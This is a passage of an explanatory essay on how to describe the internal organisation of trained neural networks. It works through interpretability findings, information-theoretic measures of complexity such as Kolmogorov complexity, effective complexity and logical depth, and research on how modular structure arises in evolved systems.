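# How to describe the organisation of large learned systems that nobody designed

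## What do people specify in a neural network, and what does training decide?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. A large language model, which produces text by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another, has billions of them. People choose the form of the program, the examples it learns from and a rule for adjusting the weights, but they don't choose the weights' values. Those are set by training, which is the process of running the rule. The finished network can do things that nobody knows how to program a computer to do directly, such as translate or summarise a document. Having trained the network gives its developers surprisingly little help in finding out how it does them. Much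 like outside investigators, they must work out which parts the system has and how those parts fit together.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

The basic unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its several inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a bias (a weight not multiplied by any input), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice keeps positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs make up a layer. A neuron's output for a particular input is its activation.

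Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. One neuron cannot manage this, because if either input alone pushes the sum up, the two together push it up further. Two neurons in a layer between input and output (a hidden layer) are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Counting the biases, two of which are zero, this network has nine weights. These are its values on every possible input, with one extra column on the right:

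| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron h₁ counts the inputs that are on. The neuron h₂ is active only when both are on, and the output subtracts it twice to cancel the count of 2. The extra column, h₁ − h₂, is 1 whenever at least one input is on. No neuron has this value as its activation, but anyone can compute it from h₁ and h₂. A fixed weighted combination of activations like this one, treated as a single quantity, is called a direction. The name comes from treating (h₁, h₂) as a point on a plane, where the combination measures how far the point lies along a particular line.

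If we keep the same layout but change the weights so that h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, the outputs are the same on all four inputs. But now one hidden neuron responds when only the first input is on and the other when only the second is on, and neither counts inputs any more. So even in a network this small, the task does not determine what the hidden neurons do.

A person picked the weights in both of these networks. According to *Breaking Through*, a chapter from a university course on neural networks, someone who knew the target function in 1969 could design a multi-layer network for it by hand, but there was no broadly effective way to train one. Back-propagation changed that by providing an efficient way to work out how much each weight contributes to the error. Rumelhart (1986) explains that the task specifies the outputs but not when the hidden units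 should be active. The learning procedure has to determine this, which "amounts to deciding what these units should represent".

### What people write down

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of a deep learning system, and the list is short. The architecture is the form of the computation: how many layers, how many neurons in each, what feeds into what. In the example it is the three formulas with the nine weights left blank. The data are inputs paired with the desired outputs, four pairs in the example. The objective is a formula, usually called the loss, that measures how far the network's outputs miss. The learning rule then changes the weights so as to bring the loss down, beginning from values that a random number generator supplies. In its simplest form the rule is

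θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the full list of weights, t is the step number and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. People set the learning rate η, a small positive number that controls the size of the step. The minus sign makes each weight move in the direction that lowers the loss.

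To see what the formula does, suppose the first network above has the correct hidden layer, but its two output weights are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and −2. It gets three cases right and outputs 1 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over the four cases, it is 0.5. Each output weight's gradient is the error (1) times the activation it multiplies, which gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second. With η at 0.1, the weights become 0.8 and −1.1, and the loss drops to 0.165. Two cases that were right are now slightly wrong, because the network outputs 0.8 where it should output 1. Further steps correct this and bring the weights to 1 and −2. In real training the hidden weights change at the same time, so the right change to each weight depends on the changes to the others.

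The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so the formula does not refer to counting or to what any neuron is for. Any set of weights that lowers the loss is acceptable. People therefore specify the training and leave the mechanism open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into networks' internal mechanisms, adds that developers do not need to understand what training produces, and almost never do.

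The line between what people specify and what training decides is a little blurred. In one sense the specification settles everything, because the same code, data and random start lead to the same weights, give or take rounding, but the only known way to find those weights is to run the training. The data are also specified only loosely. People select them in bulk and can inspect any sample, but the overall pattern has, as Simon and colleagues put it, defied simple characterisation. Choices about what to specify can also affect what is learned. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, which left each neuron with a few dozen connections instead of the thousands in an ordinary network. The researchers found that, on simple tasks, larger and sparser models used simpler sets of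 components. The constraint made a simpler mechanism more likely but did not determine which one training would produce.

People in the field often say that networks are "grown, not built". Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), uses the milder phrase "grown more than they are built" and credits the idea to Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah compares the architecture to a scaffold and the objective to the light that a plant grows towards. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes the same point with a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

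Training a network is literally like growing a plant in some ways. The weights reach their values through a very long run of small changes, none of which a person decided on, and people act on the conditions of the process far more than on its result. But the comparison fails in ways that matter for description. A tomato seed carries inherited instructions for making a tomato plant, whereas random starting weights carry no instructions. A plant adds parts as it grows, while an ordinary network has all its neurons and connections from the first step and only the connection strengths change. The people who train a network also have the equation for its growth written down, which no gardener has for a plant. Amodei's wording, that these systems are "grown more than they are built", is therefore safer than saying simply that they are grown.

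### The same thing at the size of a language model

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer in turn takes the vector as input, computes something and adds the result to it, so at any point the vector is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

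Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from one token's stream into another's, so a word early in a sentence can affect the prediction made many words later. A feed-forward layer contains neurons like the ones above and works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the vector into a score for every token that might come next. The architecture provides the heads and neurons, while the weights determine which information a head moves and what a neuron responds to.

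Elhage and colleagues note that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a stream of 1,600 numbers and 48 feed-forward layers. At that ratio, it has 6,400 neurons per layer and 307,200 in all. It has about 1.5 billion weights, which is small by present standards.

Even so, its 307,200 neurons are far too many for anyone to go through by eye. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had a later model, GPT-4, write a short explanation for each neuron, and scored each explanation by how well it accounted for the neuron's activations. The vast majority scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, a little over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, the level at which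 GPT-4 could account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Most of those neurons were not very interesting. The low scores are partly due to GPT-4, which wrote worse explanations than humans did, and partly due to the requirement that each explanation be a short sentence, which may not be enough to describe some neurons.

Lack of access did not contribute to this. The weights of GPT-2 are public, and anyone who has a model's weights can read each of them, record every activation on any input and repeat the run as often as they like. Companies keep the weights of many current models private, but their own researchers have the same access. Quanta Magazine compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron. Researchers can also overwrite one activation in the middle of a computation, or insert activations recorded on one prompt into the run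 on another, and see what happens to the output.

Yet the numbers are not an explanation, and even the edits can mislead. Researchers can sometimes change what a model knows about a concept by editing one part of it, even when there is strong evidence that a different part stores the concept. In other cases, they have switched off a component and found that others took over its function.

Amodei hardly disagrees with Simon and colleagues, although he calls these systems opaque and they write that the obstacle is complexity and not opacity. He means that nobody can say why the model chose one word over another, and they mean that every quantity in the system can be observed. Olah's comparison on the Lex Fridman Podcast fits both views. He likens the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the memory it uses as it runs, and the task is to recover the algorithm. Unlike most compiled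 programs, however, a trained network never had readable source code, so there may be nothing equally readable to recover.

### What "organisation" means

To describe a network's organisation is to say which parts it has, what each part does, how the parts connect and what arrangement they form as a whole. This is close to the first two of the three steps that Sharkey and colleagues give for reverse engineering anything: break the object into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses.

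All of this fits in a sentence for the nine-weight network, but each item is difficult for a language model. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into the neurons, heads and layers of their architecture, although these are the obvious parts to name. Many neurons and heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

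Knowing what activates a part is also not enough to know what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. A list of the texts that activate it would look the same in both cases.

A neural network's wiring diagram rules out almost no interactions between its parts. Each neuron in an ordinary layer connects to every neuron in the next, and in a transformer the residual stream links each layer to all the later ones. Describing the network's organisation requires knowing how strong the connections are and which inputs they matter for.

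The arrangement depends on the answers to all the earlier questions, as the hand-computed network shows. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, which can be read as "count the inputs that are on, then subtract two if both are". It also equals (h₁ − h₂) − h₂, which can be read as "at least one, but not both". Both readings are exactly true of the same nine weights, but the count in the first is a neuron, h₁, while "at least one" in the second is a direction, h₁ − h₂.

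## What separates lawful structure from mere complexity?

Nine weights are few enough to list, so a shorter description of them saves very little. Nobody can take in a list of the million weights in a large layer, and a shorter description exists only if the weights have some regularity. Having many parts neither guarantees regularity nor rules it out.

Weaver's *Science and Complexity* (1948) sorts the problems of science into three kinds. Problems of simplicity, such as predicting the path of a single billiard ball, have two, three or four variables. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation is already too laborious to carry out. With millions, the problem becomes easier again if one asks only about averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second. Weaver calls this disorganised complexity. Life insurers rely on it too, since they can estimate how many customers will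 die this year without knowing when any particular customer will. Problems of organised complexity lie in between, and involve many variables that depend on one another in ways that averages miss. His examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does and what determines the price of wheat.

The number of variables is not what distinguishes the last two kinds. Weaver asks the reader to line the balls up along one side of the table and start them on exactly parallel paths. They never collide, and the statistics of collisions no longer apply, although the table holds as many balls as before. (The new arrangement is also very easy to describe. Organisation spoiled one short description and supplied another.)

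A network with newly randomised weights is much like the big billiard table, and theorists can work out its average behaviour without knowing any particular weight. Training then makes the weights depend on one another. In the hand-computed network, the output weight of −2 makes sense only because of what h₂ detects. Weaver offered no way to measure how organised something is, and most later attempts start from the length of a description.

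### Why the shortest program is the wrong measure

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string and stops. A network's weights are stored as a string of bits, so the definition applies to them. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

A million zeros have a very short program. A million flips of a fair coin almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program at least c bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits. Random strings therefore score highest when complexity is measured by the length of the shortest program. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008)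 gives this as the reason for wanting a different measure, since a random string has almost no structure.

Kolmogorov complexity is also low for some things that seem full of structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, so together they make a short program that produces the trained weights by running the training. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the thousands of processor hours this takes. Yet the weights hold megabytes of information about openings and tactics. Any network can be described exactly and completely in this way, by its code, data and random seed, but the description doesn't explain how the network works.

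### A rule and what it leaves over

A more useful approach splits the description in two:

L(H) + L(D|H)

The minimum description length principle is to choose the model H of the data D that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D|H) is the number needed to specify the data given the model. If the model assigns the data a probability P, L(D|H) is −log₂ P. A more complicated model is chosen over a simpler one only if it reduces L(D|H) by more than it increases L(H).

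Take a million flips of a coin that has a 10% chance of heads. Under that model a head costs −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, and a tail costs −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15. The average per flip is

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.469

so the whole sequence takes about 469,000 bits. Stating the model (the number of flips and the bias) adds only a few dozen. More than half the length has gone, and all of the saving comes from the single fact that heads are rare. If someone shuffles the flips into a new order, the description is exactly as long as before. The sequence is very compressible and has no internal arrangement whatsoever.

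Now take the weights between 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, which form a matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. If someone drew each weight at random, a full description takes 1,000,000 numbers. But suppose the matrix is the product of two thin ones,

W = AB

where A has 1,000 rows and 10 columns and B has 10 rows and 1,000 columns. Then 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 numbers are enough. Mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank 10. In the network, this means that the layer boils its inputs down to ten weighted sums, and every neuron works from those ten alone. Or suppose each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Then the first row determines the rest, and 1,000 numbers are enough. Every neuron now looks for the same pattern at a different position.

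Shuffling the entries would destroy the saving for either structured matrix, but not for the coin. Shuffling is therefore a good rough test of whether a short description reflects how the parts are arranged or only which values are common.

A short description can still allow many choices. For any invertible 10 by 10 matrix M, the factors AM and M⁻¹B have the same product as A and B. The rank-10 description therefore shows that the layer uses ten sums, but doesn't determine which ten to name.

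### Measuring the structure without the noise

In the coin example nearly all the bits were in L(D|H), which suggests measuring organisation by the length of the model alone. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2003) call this effective complexity, and define it as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. Ay and colleagues made the idea exact. A model is a probability distribution E over strings, which Gell-Mann and Lloyd call an ensemble, and it must meet two conditions. The string x has to be a typical member of E, so its probability must not fall far below 2 to the power −H(E), where H(E) is the entropy of E, the average number of bits needed to pick out one member. And the total,

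K(E) + H(E)

must be close to the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) that any qualifying model achieves. Ay and colleagues proved that a random string of length n scores only about log₂ n, which is 20 bits for a million fair flips. They also proved that some strings score nearly their full length, so the measure isn't empty.

Effective complexity still does not measure the computation needed to produce an object. The binary digits of π score low because a short program generates them, although someone given only the digits would have a hard time finding the rule. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) treats this as a defect, since some highly organised objects score low when their organisation lies in a long computation. Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures the time a standard computer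 needs to generate the object from a random input, meaning one that cannot be shortened. According to Bennett's abstract, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces, a gas and a perfect crystal are shallow and the human body is deep. He also proved a slow-growth law, which states that no deterministic process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones. In a passage that *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes, he located the value of a message in its "buried redundancy", the parts that a receiver could have worked out alone, but only with considerable effort.

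Trained weights seem likely to have great logical depth, because the only known way to produce them is a long computation. This doesn't prove that they do, since a faster program of similar length might exist. Great depth would also show only that the weights took a lot of computation to produce, and not what that computation built.

James Crutchfield's statistical complexity measures the memory of a process that emits a stream of symbols. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) groups histories that give the same probabilities for everything that can follow, and each group is a causal state. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, which is the amount of information about the past that the best possible predictor has to keep. A biased coin has one causal state, because no history changes the odds, and it scores 0 bits. A strict alternation of 0s and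 1s has two equally likely states and scores 1 bit. If a 0 always follows a 1, but a fair coin decides what follows a 0, the process also has two states, "the last digit was 0" and "the last digit was 1". It spends two thirds of its time in the first and one third in the second, so it scores about 0.92 bits.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the epsilon-machine is the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) identifies its main drawback as the lack of a general-purpose way to construct it. Statistical complexity, the measure calculated from this model, also requires a stream of data with stable statistics. A single weight matrix isn't such a stream, but a network's activations as it reads text come closer.

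Here is how the measures compare on strings of a million binary digits:

| String | Shortest program | Effective complexity | Logical depth | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very short | Low | Shallow | 0 bits |
| Coin with 10% heads | About 469,000 bits | Low | Shallow | 0 bits |
| No two 1s in a row, otherwise random | About 667,000 bits | Low | Shallow | 0.92 bits |
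| Digits of π | Very short | Low | Deeper | 0 bits, if the digits behave like fair flips |

The shortest program is longer for the string in which 1s are never adjacent than for the string of coin flips, but only because the first string is less predictable. Of the other three measures, only statistical complexity distinguishes these two strings, and only depth singles out π. Each measure gives a number, but someone studying a network wants the description itself.

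### Patterns that have exceptions

Patterns in trained networks are rarely exact, so it matters whether a description with errors can describe something real. The philosopher Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that it can. His example is six pictures of 900 dots each, all printed by a program that draws five black bars on a white background. The program also flips some dots at random, from about 1% in the cleanest picture to 50% in the noisiest.

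Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The cleanest picture can be sent as "five bars, except for the following dots". With around nine exceptions at about ten bits each, this takes some 90 bits plus the statement of the pattern. At 10% noise, a plain list of exceptions would save nothing, because 90 exceptions at ten bits each also take 900 bits. The coding used for the biased coin needs only about 420 bits for the exceptions at this noise level. It needs about 730 at 25% noise and all 900 at 50%, because nothing of the bars is left.

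Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He rules out the apparent shortcut of naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter, because the receiver needs a system that works for every possible picture of 900 dots, and the longest name in such a system needs 900 bits.

The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose a trained 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is close to a rank-10 product. At 16 bits per weight, the full matrix takes 16 million bits, while the product's two factors take 320,000. If the errors are small enough to write in 6 bits each, correcting every weight takes another 6 million. The rank-10 pattern is real by Dennett's criterion, because 6.3 million is less than 16 million, even though corrections make up about 95% of the description. The bit count doesn't show whether anyone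 can safely ignore the corrections. To find out, researchers have to delete them and see whether the network's outputs change.

### Who decides what counts as noise?

Calling those corrections "errors" already assumes that the rank-10 part is the pattern. Gell-Mann and Lloyd accepted the general point. *Measuring complexity* (2019) notes that they called their measure subjective because the observer decides which features count as regular. Any data set can be split into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, so one could further object that perhaps every split is equally real, in which case calling a split "real" doesn't distinguish it from any other.

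One reply is to count the bits needed to state both a pattern and its exceptions. A gerrymandered pattern takes many bits to state, and if it fits badly, its exceptions add more. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) explains that Gell-Mann and Lloyd favoured the model with the smallest total information and, among models that tie, the one with the smallest effective complexity. The second criterion is needed to reject a "model" that simply quotes all 469,000 bits of the compressed coin flips. Such a model leaves no noise, yet its total is about as small as that of the sensible model.

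This removes much of the freedom, but not all of it. Ay and colleagues point out that every string comes out simple if the tolerance for near-ties is wide enough. Gell-Mann and Lloyd, quoted in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010), warned that without further conditions "every entity would come out simple!" They therefore let the observer require a model to account for particular features. A physicist who thinks the value of some constant of nature is important will then accept only theories that explain it, and will find the universe more complex than a colleague who treats the value as an accident. The result therefore still depends on the observer's judgement about which conditions to impose.

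Dennett's reply is to let people bet on the patterns they see. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds further order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. If both patterns are real, both bettors get rich. They differ over how much work greater accuracy is worth, and neither has to be wrong. Someone betting on an imaginary pattern would go broke. This seems to me the most convincing reply, because choosing a pattern doesn't let bettors decide whether they will make money from it.

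Finzi and colleagues make the distinction between structure and randomness depend on the observer's computing power. They fix a time limit, find the program within that limit that gives the shortest two-part description of the data, and call the length of that program the data's epiplexity. Whatever the program cannot predict counts as random for an observer with that limit. They tested the idea on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on 64 cells and trained language-model networks to predict the final row from the starting row. The networks learned rule 15 quickly, since there is little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30 and improved slowly and steadily on rule 54.

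An observer with unlimited time would find all three rules perfectly lawful, but to these networks the output of rule 30 was noise. Random starting weights are similar. The software library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. A few lines of code and a seed therefore describe the entire list, but someone without the seed has no practical way to discover this. The boundary in the experiment depends on how Finzi and colleagues measured it. They estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks, and their simpler method typically gives values several times larger than their more rigorous one, although the two correlate well.

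The objection is right that somebody has to choose which data to describe, which errors matter and how much computation to allow. But once those choices are fixed, whether one description is shorter than another is a matter of fact.

### From a summary to a law

Real patterns differ in how much they commit their finder to. The weakest useful statement is a summary of observations: "in this layer, 900 of the 1,000 rows are close to shifted copies of the row above". It may be true and save many bits while implying nothing about any other layer. A statistical regularity goes further, for example "layers trained on images tend to have shifted rows". It gives a direction and leads people to expect more cases, but it allows exceptions and leaves open how large the effect is and where it stops. A law has an exact form, such as

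w(i, j) = v(j − i)

for the weight from input j to neuron i, together with a stated scope (which architectures, which data, what margin of error) and successful predictions about networks that nobody used to find it.

By this standard, OpenAI's count of about 1,000 well-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL is a summary. The finding that larger and sparser models used simpler sets of components on simple tasks is a statistical regularity. The best-known candidates for laws are scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data.

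A system can follow a precise law without being organised. Another million flips of the biased coin will produce 100,000 heads, give or take a few hundred. Weaver noted that the laws of thermodynamics rest on statistics in the same way. An exact law about a network's average error could hold even if the weights had no arrangement that anyone could describe.

A system can also be organised at a level where no law holds without exception. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow an exceptionless rule: a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. A five-cell shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and a shape called an eater can consume a glider in four steps, provided no stray debris gets in the way. People who know about gliders and eaters can predict large configurations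 without computing each cell, with a small risk of error. A network's multiplications and additions are like the rule for the cells. We know them exactly, but we can't tell from them which larger patterns to look for.

### Structure can be shown, but its absence can't be proved

Running a short program and checking that it outputs a given string is enough to show that the string has structure, because the string's Kolmogorov complexity is then at most the program's length. Even a modest shortening is unlikely to be luck. In a programming language fixed beforehand, fewer than one random string in a million has a program 20 bits shorter than itself.

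Showing that a string has no structure would mean ruling out every shorter program that could produce it. Some of these programs never stop, so nobody can finish checking them all (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2016). Kolmogorov complexity is therefore uncomputable, and we can get only upper bounds on it (*Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, 2012).

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that a reliable system of mathematics cannot prove, for any particular string, that its complexity exceeds some large number L. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If such a proof existed, a program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the string it is about. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of L, so for large L it is much shorter than L bits. But it prints a string that was proved to have no program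 that short, which is a contradiction. According to Finzi and colleagues, the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. The weights of GPT-2 XL take up 24 billion bits at 16 bits each, and nobody could prove that their shortest description needs even a small fraction of that.

For a narrow class of patterns, we can prove that a matrix contains none. For example, the rank of a matrix is easy to compute, and a matrix of rank 1,000 has no exact rank-10 factors. But if we randomly reorder the rows and columns of the matrix of shifted rows, the result looks random and its rank will almost always be 1,000. This reordering is fair because neurons in an ordinary layer have no natural order. The matrix can still be described by 1,000 numbers and two orderings of about 8,500 bits each, or some 33,000 bits in all. Someone who tested only for low rank would correctly report none, but would miss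 a description nearly 500 times shorter than the matrix.

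## Are designed systems easier to describe than undesigned ones?

Whoever reordered that matrix could give the short description at once, because they know how they made it. Engineers are usually in the same position with the things they build. A designed system has parts with intended functions, boundaries that limit how the parts affect one another, and documents that record both. People describing a trained network start with none of these. But designed systems aren't always easier to describe, because evolution sometimes produces well-separated parts without a designer, and a designed system can be very hard to describe without the documents.

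### Why separate parts shorten a description

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) used the example of a building to explain the value of separate parts. The outer walls let no heat through, thick walls divide the inside into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

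Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions inside each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not zero. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run responds to them only in aggregate, as a room responds to the average temperature next door. This can make the system's description much shorter. If there are 100 cubicles and any two can exchange heat, a full description needs 4,950 rates of heat flow, one per pair. If the cubicles form ten rooms of ten, it needs only 495, with 45 for each room and another 45 between rooms.

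Simon also uses a story to explain why complex things so often have this form. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, ten subassemblies into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but when he stops to answer the phone, he loses only the one he is working on.

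Let p be the chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, and let E(n) be the average number of additions, including failed ones, that it takes to complete an assembly of n parts. He has to reach n − 1 parts and then try one more, and with probability p he has to start again. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p E(n)

which gives

E(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

Tempus needs E(1,000) additions per watch, and Hora needs 111 × E(10):

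| Chance of a call per addition | Tempus | Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,720 | about 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 | about 2,000 |

Simon's own estimate for the last row is 4,000. He used a shortcut that counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although nine out of ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts. Correcting this doesn't affect his point. But if nobody phones, as in the first row, Hora does 11% more work than Tempus because joining the subassemblies takes extra steps, so subassemblies are worth having only if something keeps interrupting the work.

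### A circuit that nobody divided into parts

Engineers also separate parts because they couldn't do the work otherwise. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, points out that designing a circuit without separating its parts would take equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers therefore break a system into parts that they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Thompson wanted to see what a circuit could do without these restrictions.

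Thompson used a chip with reconfigurable cells that can each perform a simple logical operation on signals from their four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set the operations and connections of 100 cells. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding the output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. This is hard because the circuit had no clock, and each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. Thompson started with 50 random strings, tried each one on the real chip, and bred the next 50 mainly from the best performers, with a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly, as far as he could see on an oscilloscope.

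To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold the outputs of randomly chosen cells constant and keep each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. The result of one cell's operation went nowhere, but holding it constant still damaged performance severely. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Either way, a complete and correct wiring diagram would have left out part of the mechanism.

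Later analysis explained much of the circuit, but not how it stores the length of an input pulse. The unconnected cells lie next to signal paths and slightly alter their timing. When the input goes high, the whole circuit appears to settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, yet when the input drops again, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation of the same logic nor a copy made from separate chips did this, so some unidentified property of the original chip must have stored the pulse's length.

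An engineer would be unlikely to produce this circuit, and even less likely to be able to document it. But it is only one circuit, and Thompson was not surprised that it lacked separate parts, because nothing in his set-up favoured them.

### Evolution can produce modules too

Simon told the story of the watchmakers to explain evolution. A complex form can appear much sooner if its intermediate stages are stable, even by purely random processes. Among possible complex forms, he wrote, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". On this view, separate parts are no more a sign of design than of evolution. Simon also considered that the systems we know may look hierarchical because we fail to notice or understand the ones that aren't, but he thought evolution was at least half the explanation.

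Living things have many separate parts. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post, mentions protein subunits that keep working after biologists fuse them to other proteins, and genes that can turn a fly's antennae into legs. It says that genetic algorithms, the kind of simulated evolution that Thompson used, usually produce a mess instead. The difference must therefore come from the conditions under which evolution happens.

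Kashtan and Alon (2005) identified one such condition in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to output 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is on and exactly one of the last two is on. The other goal replaced the "and" with "or". The circuits were usually not modular when the goal stayed constant, but when it switched between the two every 20 generations, they developed a module for each pair of inputs. Each module computed the same function as the nine-weight network from the beginning of this report, and a few connections combined their results.

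The two goals differ only in the final step, so a circuit with modules needs only a small change at the end when the goal switches, while a tangled circuit may need changes everywhere. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the switching guides evolution towards circuits that need few changes to become good solutions to any of the goals. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a later model that is simple enough to solve with equations and helps explain why switching goals can also make evolution faster. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that under a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because connections that cut across them improve its performance.

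The evidence from real organisms is weaker. The bacterial study found a link between how much a species' environment varies and how modular its metabolism is. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* repeated the analysis with more complete data on metabolic reactions and could not confirm the link.

Modules can also evolve under a constant goal if selection penalises connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a small artificial retina. Networks selected only for performance became non-modular, while those also selected for having fewer connections became modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found a similar effect for hierarchy. Their networks did not become hierarchical without a penalty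 on connections, even when the task was hierarchical. Networks evolved with the penalty were modular and hierarchical, performed better, and adapted faster to new environments.

Researchers have proposed other ways that modularity could evolve. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules evolve when a single set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity without losing an old one, as when different organs develop from the same genome. Modules might even arise without being useful. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists one such possibility, that they are a side effect of gene duplication. Changing goals also don't always produce modules. In the host-parasite simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target kept alternating, but modularity did not increase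 under any combination of parameters.

### A designed chip without its documents

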